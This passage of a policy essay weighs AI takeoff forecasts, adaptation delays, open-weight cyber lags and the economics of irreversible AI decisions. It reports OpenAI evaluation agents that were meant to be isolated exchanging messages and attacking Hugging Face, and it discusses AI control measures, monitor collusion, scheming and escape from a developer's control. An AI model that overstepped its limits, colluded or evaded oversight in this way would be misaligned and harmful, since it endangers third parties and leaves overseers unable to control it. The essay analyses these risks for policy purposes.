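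Alexander's second objection, which he had also made to Cowen, is that ignorance about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. He draws a comparison with COVID-19, using Cowen's distinction of 3 March 2020 between "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who thought the worst scenarios unlikely because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The base-raters were wrong. Alexander anticipates the complaint that he could equally have picked the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, and answers that he asks only for the best available judgement. That answer is fair, but it does not settle how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow-diffusion argument is itself a base-rate judgement, and it has evidence behind it.

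The same principle applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. A footnote in the essay contains a partial answer, which is that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle of legitimate government. It can justify leaving developers alone when the evidence is balanced, but it does not make a takeoff less likely, and it is not an argument against a hedge that restricts nobody.

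### Forecasts of when, and of how fast

Nearly all published forecasts estimate when some form of advanced AI will arrive, not how fast it will improve afterward. Human-level AI might arrive in 2050 and improve enormously within six months, or arrive in 2030 and improve slowly for decades. Only the speed of improvement affects whether a society would have time to respond.

The largest regular survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the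 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by 2050 and a 25 percent chance that it would happen before the end of 2039.

The condition is easy to overlook. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039, so the experts do not think AGI is more likely than not by 2050. Asking people what a panel will agree on is also a confusing way to ask what they think will happen. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed an error in how the institute had reported an earlier question of that kind, and the institute then corrected it.

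The panel did not forecast the speed of a takeoff, but its answers to one question imply a rough ceiling on the probability of a fast one. Panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where electricity ranks at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave level 10 a probability of 11 percent and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. If a fast takeoff before 2040 would belong at level 10, each group's average probability for one can hardly exceed its figure for that level. The ceiling would be higher if some takeoffs belonged at level 9.

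Similar average forecasts can hide a lot of disagreement and uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

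The AI Futures Project forecasts a different milestone, the automated coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines* (2026) shows that he had moved his dates later during 2025. One would expect such a reversal within months from someone responding to evidence, but also from someone with little firm evidence to go on.

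Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts again in August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where their colleague Brendan Halstead gave his own for the first time. The group's dates moved slightly earlier, and the three judged that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. They also made explicit that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption matters because the p in the break-even formula should be the probability of a takeoff if the government does not adopt the hedge, and a forecast that already counts on regulation would understate it. But the new assumption overstates p, because it also removes delays that would happen even without the hedge.

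| Who | When | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 2024 | Parity with humans on graduate exams before 2040 | None | 96% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same (80% likely) | Median 2047 |
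| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Not made explicit | Median mid-2028 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | Fastest feasible progress | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A company could have an automated coder many years before a commercial system beat good professionals in every office job.

### A survey that asked about acceleration

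*Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) is a rare survey about the speed of AI progress. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran this pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. It measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, so twice the computing power used twice as efficiently counts as a fourfold increase. The speed would have tripled if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

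The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. A takeoff before 2029 would involve an acceleration at least this large, so each group should consider such a takeoff even less likely. Neither figure covers takeoffs that start later.

The participants then considered how their estimates would change if evaluations showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5 percent. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed few participants' estimates, because many already expected such scores by 2027. The two groups therefore roughly agreed on which observation would bring their estimates together.

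The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. On this evidence, the two groups disagree far more about the loss, L, than about the probability of an acceleration. METR calls the results only suggestive, since the study had 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

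### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

An acceleration would sustain itself if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to bring the next one sooner, without requiring ever more human effort. The available measurements show that AI helps researchers, but the size of the effect is disputed. The August update from the AI Futures Project lists estimates of how much faster AI makes programmers. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR believes is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, and their average estimate was 4 times. Kokotajlo settles on an estimate of 2 times.

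Faster programming does not speed up research by the same factor. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole project goes only 1.6 times faster, and the remaining work becomes the bottleneck. In the joint statement in Asterisk, both sides accepted this reasoning for the period before strong AGI, but they disagree about whether the bottlenecks will last. In Kapoor and Narayanan's two case studies from August 2026, agents could not yet do open-ended research, which suggests that the bottlenecks remain. Halstead mentions preliminary results that point the other way, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions on tasks with checkable answers.

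Kokotajlo's simplest model shows how much depends on the starting estimate. It assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when the speedup reaches 20. If the speedup today is u, the wait in months is

5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

If u is 2, the wait is about 21 months and the milestone arrives in spring 2028. If u is 4, the wait is 13 months, and if u is 1.04, it is about 44. Current estimates of u, which people can already observe, therefore put the milestone anywhere between autumn 2027 and spring 2030.

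The model does not produce a takeoff speed, so the three forecasters use a larger one and adjust its results by judgement. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, Halstead caps the length of each simulated takeoff at a limit drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years or none. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he gives a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months. These corrections are sensible, and they are exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by subjective probability. Until recently the larger model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI system with new algorithms. Including it made very fast takeoffs less likely, and the August update includes a warning that there may be other such omissions.

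### The two admissions

Narayanan and Kapoor make two admissions in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that bear on p and L. The first is that if they are wrong, their error is more likely to be "wholesale" than slight. They say this while warning against mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027*, since a mixture may contradict itself. The admission concerns the size of a possible error, not its likelihood, so it supports a large L in the argument from unequal costs.

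Their other admission, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, does concern likelihood. It makes progress in automated AI research evidence about p, even for people who doubt that self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff. Let r be the probability that AI comes to automate its own development, and t the probability that a fast takeoff then follows. A fast takeoff by definition starts from AI that can automate AI research, so p = r × t. Someone might be 95 percent confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside bottlenecks would stop a takeoff, and still think there is a 50 percent chance of self-improvement. For that person p is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent, which equals the break-even probability of the cheap and effective hedge in the earlier example.

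Narayanan and Kapoor have not given figures for r or t. Their guide suggests a low r for the near future, since they think the AI community is nowhere close to self-improvement. In the joint statement, they accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful. But that test would give a result only after the event that a hedge is meant to prepare for, while evidence about automated research could come earlier.

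### Whether the argument needs a number

The argument from unequal costs requires only that the probability of a fast takeoff exceed a hedge's break-even probability. People who disagree about the first number may still agree that it exceeds the second. Someone who puts the probability at 4 percent and someone who puts it at 40 should both accept a hedge that breaks even at 2.5 percent. Neither should accept one that breaks even at 60 percent, such as the weak hedge with side effects. Disagreement matters only for hedges whose break-even points fall within the range of estimates. For those, a government needs a rule for acting on a range of probabilities.

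A person torn between two estimates has to decide how to combine them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a takeoff is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. The ordinary average is about 5 percent, while the geometric mean is 1 percent, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher. A hedge that breaks even at 2.5 percent is therefore justified under the ordinary average but not under the geometric mean. Since the expected loss is the probability p times the loss L, the ordinary average is the right one here. But the higher estimate determines almost all of that average, so whoever supplies it has great influence over policy. Narayanan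 and Kapoor's demand that forecasters explain their figures applies most strongly to that person.

Comparing p with a threshold also moves some of the guesswork to the threshold itself, which depends on L and on e, the share of the loss that the hedge removes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as in size. A government could be confident that p is above 2.5 percent and still not know whether that is the right threshold.

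The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about restrictions agreed with them that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether the policies shouldn't also do so if the risk is high.

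## Whether there would be time to adapt

Premise 2 of the argument from unequal costs holds that nobody could build defences once a fast takeoff had begun. Whether that is true depends on how quickly a society responds to a new AI capability and how quickly the capability grows and spreads. Researchers can roughly estimate both, and the events of 2026 provide more figures than those of any earlier year.

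Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Nonproliferation, by contrast, is meant to change how far the capability spreads. They recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

### The four delays

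Adapting to a new capability takes four steps, each with its own delay. Someone has to notice that the capability exists. Someone with authority has to decide what to do about it. People then have to build a defence and spread it to everyone who needs it. Call the delays N, D, B and S, and let W be the time between a capability's first appearance and the day when people who would misuse it can get hold of it. Adaptation succeeds if

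N + D + B + S ≤ W.

The sum overstates the time needed if people work on several steps at once, and any step finished before the capability appeared adds nothing to it. Some organisations never install anything, so spreading never quite ends, and S has to mean the time until few enough organisations are still exposed.

Noticing can take a few weeks when a model is public and someone is ready to test it. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July. Anyone could download the model during that time.

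Deciding takes years if it requires a new law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, began a year later, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not fine those providers until 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Legislators only added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so it is a little fairer to count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gives a delay of 44 months. An amending law moved the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Future models won't each need a new law, since the Act applies stricter duties to any general-purpose model trained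 with more than a set amount of computing power.

In software, the defence is usually a corrected version of the program, and building it may be the shortest step in adapting. The security expert Bruce Schneier reports that Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to produce.

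Spreading a software fix takes longer than writing it. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victims have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). IT teams often have to test a patch to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many patches require downtime. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public, before most companies would even have met to approve the patch. Experts told Axios to expect a gap of two to three years between when attackers start automating and when defenders benefit from AI. This is an industry forecast, and nobody has measured the gap. If it is even roughly right, spreading takes longer than noticing and building combined.

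### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. In "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calculated that the length of task models complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. AISI's older *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks alone.

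For a defender who needs a year to respond, the length of task that AI can handle would grow about 17-fold in that time if it doubled every 89 days, 7-fold if it doubled every 4.2 months and not quite 3-fold if it doubled every eight months. While the EU was working on its rules, the 50 percent horizon measured by METR rose more than 270-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026.

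METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so its data cannot show whether the trend has continued since. A model that completes tasks twice as long also does not do twice the damage. Some defences keep working through many doublings. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA checks the order itself, no matter how capable the model that helped the customer write it. For such defences, the growth rate matters less than W, the time before attackers get the capability.

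### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to adapt an adaptation buffer. She notes that training the best model in the world costs more every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip just a couple of years later. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owned a large plot of land.

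Toner concludes that governments cannot keep a given capability out of the wrong hands indefinitely, but they do know in advance what bad actors will soon be able to do. Before then, they could teach the operators of critical infrastructure about the coming threats and help them rework their security. They could also fund defensive software built with the best models, so that the defences are in wide use before the attacks are. Against biological weapons, her suggestions include broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. She says she is not an expert in either field and that the lists only sketch the kind of effort she means.

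She favours two ways of lengthening the buffer. One is limited nonproliferation, such as the existing practice of keeping the most advanced models private for some months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. The other is better forecasting, because the buffer can begin before a capability exists if people see it coming clearly enough. She thought this had already happened with models that help novices make known pathogens. In the inequality above, W is the warning time plus the lag before the capability becomes widely available.

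Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to provide a few extra months, but how much those months help depends on how long adaptation takes. Three more months would greatly help a hospital that needs six months to update its systems and has four, but would barely help a legislature that needs 44 months.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may fail. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer for that capability. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". She argues that adaptation is better than clamping down on access, but does not claim that it will be enough.

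### How long open-weight models take to catch up

For many capabilities, the buffer ends when an open-weight model matches the closed models that had the capability first. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking skills alone and described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its earlier findings.

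| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

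AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its figures the buffer was shrinking. Epoch AI's figures showed the lag in overall capability growing slightly. The measurements may be too high or too low. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight.

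Every figure in the table is far below 44 months, and below the two to three years that the experts expect defenders to need. So adaptation to misuse will succeed only if most of the work is finished before the buffer opens or the remaining work needs no new law. American policy may not cover the point at which the buffer closes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but reportedly not open-weight ones.

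### Reaction times in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. This was limited nonproliferation of the kind Toner supports. A post embedded in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper on what 13 large American firms did with their access. The firms disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms would suggest, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40 percent. Anthropic chose the 13 firms itself, and flaws still have to be patched after they are found.

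Few defenders had planned for a model as strong as Mythos Preview so early. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compiles the public evidence. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but its effect on finding flaws was unclear because spending on the search rose at the same time. Anyone who had scheduled defences by extending the trend would have expected such a model around November.

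If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November. AISI warned that its figures could not predict this because the jump in April was so large. In August, a joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3, the new open-weight leader, was still far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By November, the gap looked smaller in one test, in which the evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 percent at a fraction of the price, according to Mediafax, citing WIRED. Neither evaluation shows an open-weight model equalling Mythos Preview, so the lag may have been longer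 than seven months.

Defenders were already under visible strain by then. In late October a run of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and notes reports that emergency responders were overstretched. He takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, with more people brought in to patch the internet. The same week Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could exploit some Firefox flaws after the fixes were published but before users had received the update. For those flaws, distributing the fix took longer than the entire buffer.

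Agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training on 18 August, Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its defence less than a month after Z.ai had released it, The Next Web reports. That counts in favour of open-weight models, since the defender did not have to ask anyone for access.

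On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, failed every time. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the whole change could have happened between two annual risk reviews. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours per run, and its successor took 15.4. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network, so the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

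In these cases people noticed within days or months, and companies decided within weeks. These dates make people look quicker to respond than they are, because incidents that nobody noticed aren't included.

### Defences built before the clock starts

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the inequality counts the work as starting later than it does. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that harm arises at deployment, so people have many points at which to intervene. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists the controls they rely on. Companies can test a system before deployment, monitor it in use, limit it to the abilities its job requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it exceeds set limits, and have simpler, more trusted AI systems supervise it. A company that already has these controls does not have to invent them after each advance, and the same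 is true of most resilience measures.

The argument is strongest where an attack needs more than a model. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that making a biological weapon still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that no text fully conveys. Each requirement gives defenders another chance to stop an attack, and governments can start work on all of these defences now.

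Cyberattacks have fewer such steps. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, and this concession weakens their position more than they acknowledge. If hospitals and small government agencies take years to adopt AI, they will also take years to adopt AI-based defences. Slow diffusion gives people in factories and offices time to adjust, but in cybersecurity it mainly lengthens S without lengthening W.

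Kapoor and Narayanan answer that automated tools have found software flaws faster than people can for years, and that defenders adopted them too because they were free. They admit that attackers held the advantage for a while on the early internet, when teenagers could bring down leading online shops and search engines. Defenders were able to catch up because the damage was temporary. For harms of that kind, adapting late allows more damage but still works.

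AI might also shorten the time defences take to spread. In the Windows on Theory post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI agents could give even small organisations a permanent security staff to install patches and watch their networks. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, although attackers may adopt it earlier. He is less sure that defenders will benefit more when it comes to biological and similar weapons, and he regards limits on what models will answer as a way to "buy time" for stronger defences.

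Preparation also requires some idea of what to prepare for, and predictions about AI have a mixed record. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a harm linked to chatbots that flatter their users. The AI manipulation of elections that many people had thought imminent did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason to build general adaptability, but it is also a reason to expect that some defences will not exist when people first need them.

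### Loss of control inside a laboratory

Misuse allows a buffer because a developer has the capability before the attacker does. If the danger is that an AI system escapes the control of the company that built it, the harm can begin without the capability spreading. W then consists only of the warning that comes before the dangerous system. Toner excludes this case from her argument because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools and none with machines more capable than themselves. In this case she is more hopeful about measures such as export controls, which can reduce the number of actors able to build the largest computing clusters, though they cannot stop someone from running a small model at home.

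How much warning there would be depends partly on whether an AI can become dangerously capable without contact with the outside world. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for 20 years and have had to learn from field trials at every stage. If AI research is more like chess, a company could make a lot of progress before anyone outside noticed, but if it is more like driving, each advance has to wait for deployment, where outsiders can see it.

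Barak expects warning signs. He thinks present models fail in ways related to the task they were given and do not secretly pursue some unrelated aim, so one AI system can monitor another without much fear that the two will collude. He admits that scheming could emerge as capabilities grow, and he recommends monitoring throughout training to catch it before a model becomes good at hiding it. He also expects misalignment to either shrink or grow, rather than stay level, as AI systems help to build their successors.

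Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling an AI without aligning it is possible and not even particularly hard. The July attack is evidence that it is harder than they think. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack is also a counterexample to the rule that harm arises at deployment, unless "deployment" includes a company's own tests. OpenAI contained the agents and the damage was limited, but the episode shows that a company can lose control of its systems for days without knowing it.

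The relative importance of the four delays is different inside a laboratory. Spreading, the longest delay in cybersecurity, almost disappears, because only a handful of companies need the defence. Noticing may take an outsider much longer, because a government that only reviews models before their release does not see how a company uses them internally. Lawfare criticises such reviews for this reason, since some of the most serious future risks may come from internal use. Deciding is quick if the company does it itself, as OpenAI did in August, but then the public depends on the company's willingness to stop. If the decision needs a new law, it could come too late. The EU's AI Act came into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it, so a two-year takeoff would end before a similar law, proposed on its first day, took effect. Only a rule that legislators had adopted beforehand, with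 thresholds low enough to be crossed early, could apply in time.

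## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

A government that may be unable to react once a takeoff begins has to set its rules beforehand, while it still knows little about how fast AI will improve. It could hold a technology back until researchers know more, but whether that is wise depends partly on which decisions it could reverse later. It cannot recall an open-weight model the way it can end a subsidy. Economists worked out in the 1970s how irreversibility should affect a choice.

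### The irreversibility effect

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Claude Henry, 1974) analyse choices such as whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. Nobody can restore the wilderness afterwards, and people will learn more about its value as time passes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected gains and losses of developing now, but leaves out the value of being able to drop the project if the news is bad. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. The stronger case for caution that results is called the irreversibility effect.

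Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of a new technology. Releasing it now yields 10 at once. After that it yields 40 if the technology is safe, which is 80 percent likely, or a loss of 100 if it is not. The expected value is

10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 22.

Immediate release has an expected value of 22, so a plain cost-benefit calculation favours it over never releasing. Waiting one period and then releasing anyway gives up the first 10 and leaves 12. But if the government learns during that period whether the technology is safe, it can release only in the safe case, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 40, or 32. The information is worth 20, the difference between 32 and 12, and waiting gives up 10, so waiting beats immediate release by 10.

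Because these are plain averages, the result holds even if the government is not averse to risk, but it depends on the loss being irreversible. If the government could release the technology, learn the truth and withdraw it before the loss occurred, immediate release would yield 10 + 32 = 42, and waiting would be a mistake.

The effect is less clear-cut when the choice is one of degree, such as how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

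### Where the information comes from

The government may not learn the truth during the delay. If it learns it with probability s, then with these numbers waiting yields 12 + 20s, which exceeds the 22 from immediate release only when s is above one half.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that AI works this way. His *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) compares different assumptions about how regulators learn. It finds that when they learn only from real-world use, it is generally better to adopt AI faster, so that harms come to light sooner, and more so if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*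 lists misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. In the example, a government that can learn only from use has an s of zero while it waits, so waiting yields 12 and release yields 22.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends an intermediate choice, which is to run small-scale experiments that reveal harms while the damage can still be limited. Suppose the government first allows release to a tenth of users, and this reveals whether the technology is safe. The trial earns 1 instead of 10, and if the technology is unsafe, it does 10 in damage instead of 100. The expected value is 1 + 32 − 2 = 31, almost as good as learning the truth for free. But that result depends on the harm being proportional to the number of users. If the unsafe technology does its full damage however few people use it, the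 trial's expected value is only 13.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 22 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 32 |
| Trial on a tenth of users, harm limited to them | 31 |
| Trial on a tenth of users, harm not limited | 13 |

Gans's argument therefore fits AI as normal technology much better than it fits a fast takeoff. Chatbots that disrupt schools do more damage when more schools use them, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control might do the same damage whether it had ten users or ten million. Institutes such as AISI can also learn something about that danger by testing models before the public adopts them.

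*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It models an economy of many sectors that adopts a productive but possibly harmful technology and learns about its risks over time. The best path is gradual adoption, which typically starts slowly and then speeds up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because it would do more harm if it turned out badly, which makes it more valuable to learn about the risks first. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt the technology inefficiently. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively recommend a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular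 sectors. This is closer to the regulation of specific uses that Narayanan and Kapoor support than to nonproliferation.

Learning is also harder if a disaster takes time to appear. With problems like pandemics and climate change in mind, Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model experiments in which reaching an untried level of some quantity may cause a catastrophe after a random delay. Past actions may already have set off a catastrophe, so the best policy depends on them, and it can be right to stop experimenting and resume later. In the example, suppose an unsafe technology has only an even chance of showing its harm during a trial. After a trial with no trouble, the probability that the technology is unsafe falls from 20 percent to 11 percent, so a government would be wrong to take the trial as proof of safety.

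### Restrictions can be irreversible too

The example assumed that the government would lift the delay once it learned that the technology was safe. Suppose the delay becomes a permanent ban with probability b, and that a ban yields nothing. Waiting with full learning is then worth 32(1 − b), which falls below 22 when b is above about 31 percent. The risk of a ban also raises the chance of learning needed to justify waiting. If b is 10 percent, that chance must be above about 62 percent, rather than 50 percent.

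Climate economists encountered this problem early. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers pollutants that build up over time. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today because it cannot undo the pollution. But it may also want to invest less in pollution control, because it cannot recover money spent on equipment that proves unnecessary. Saphores and Carr find that these opposing reasons leave no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty about the environment is small, but that society should curb emissions at once when that uncertainty is large enough.

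AI policy can lead to irreversible losses whether it restricts too little or too much. The publication or theft of a model cannot be undone, and neither can a takeoff that ends in disaster. Restrictions can be hard to reverse too, since a licensing agency's staff want to keep their jobs and the companies it has licensed may like being protected from new rivals. Researchers who move abroad may not return, and power that a restriction concentrates may stay concentrated. Deaths from a disease that a delayed technology would have cured are also permanent. Premise 4 of the argument from unequal costs, that a government can recover the cost of a hedge by ending it, is therefore true only of some hedges.

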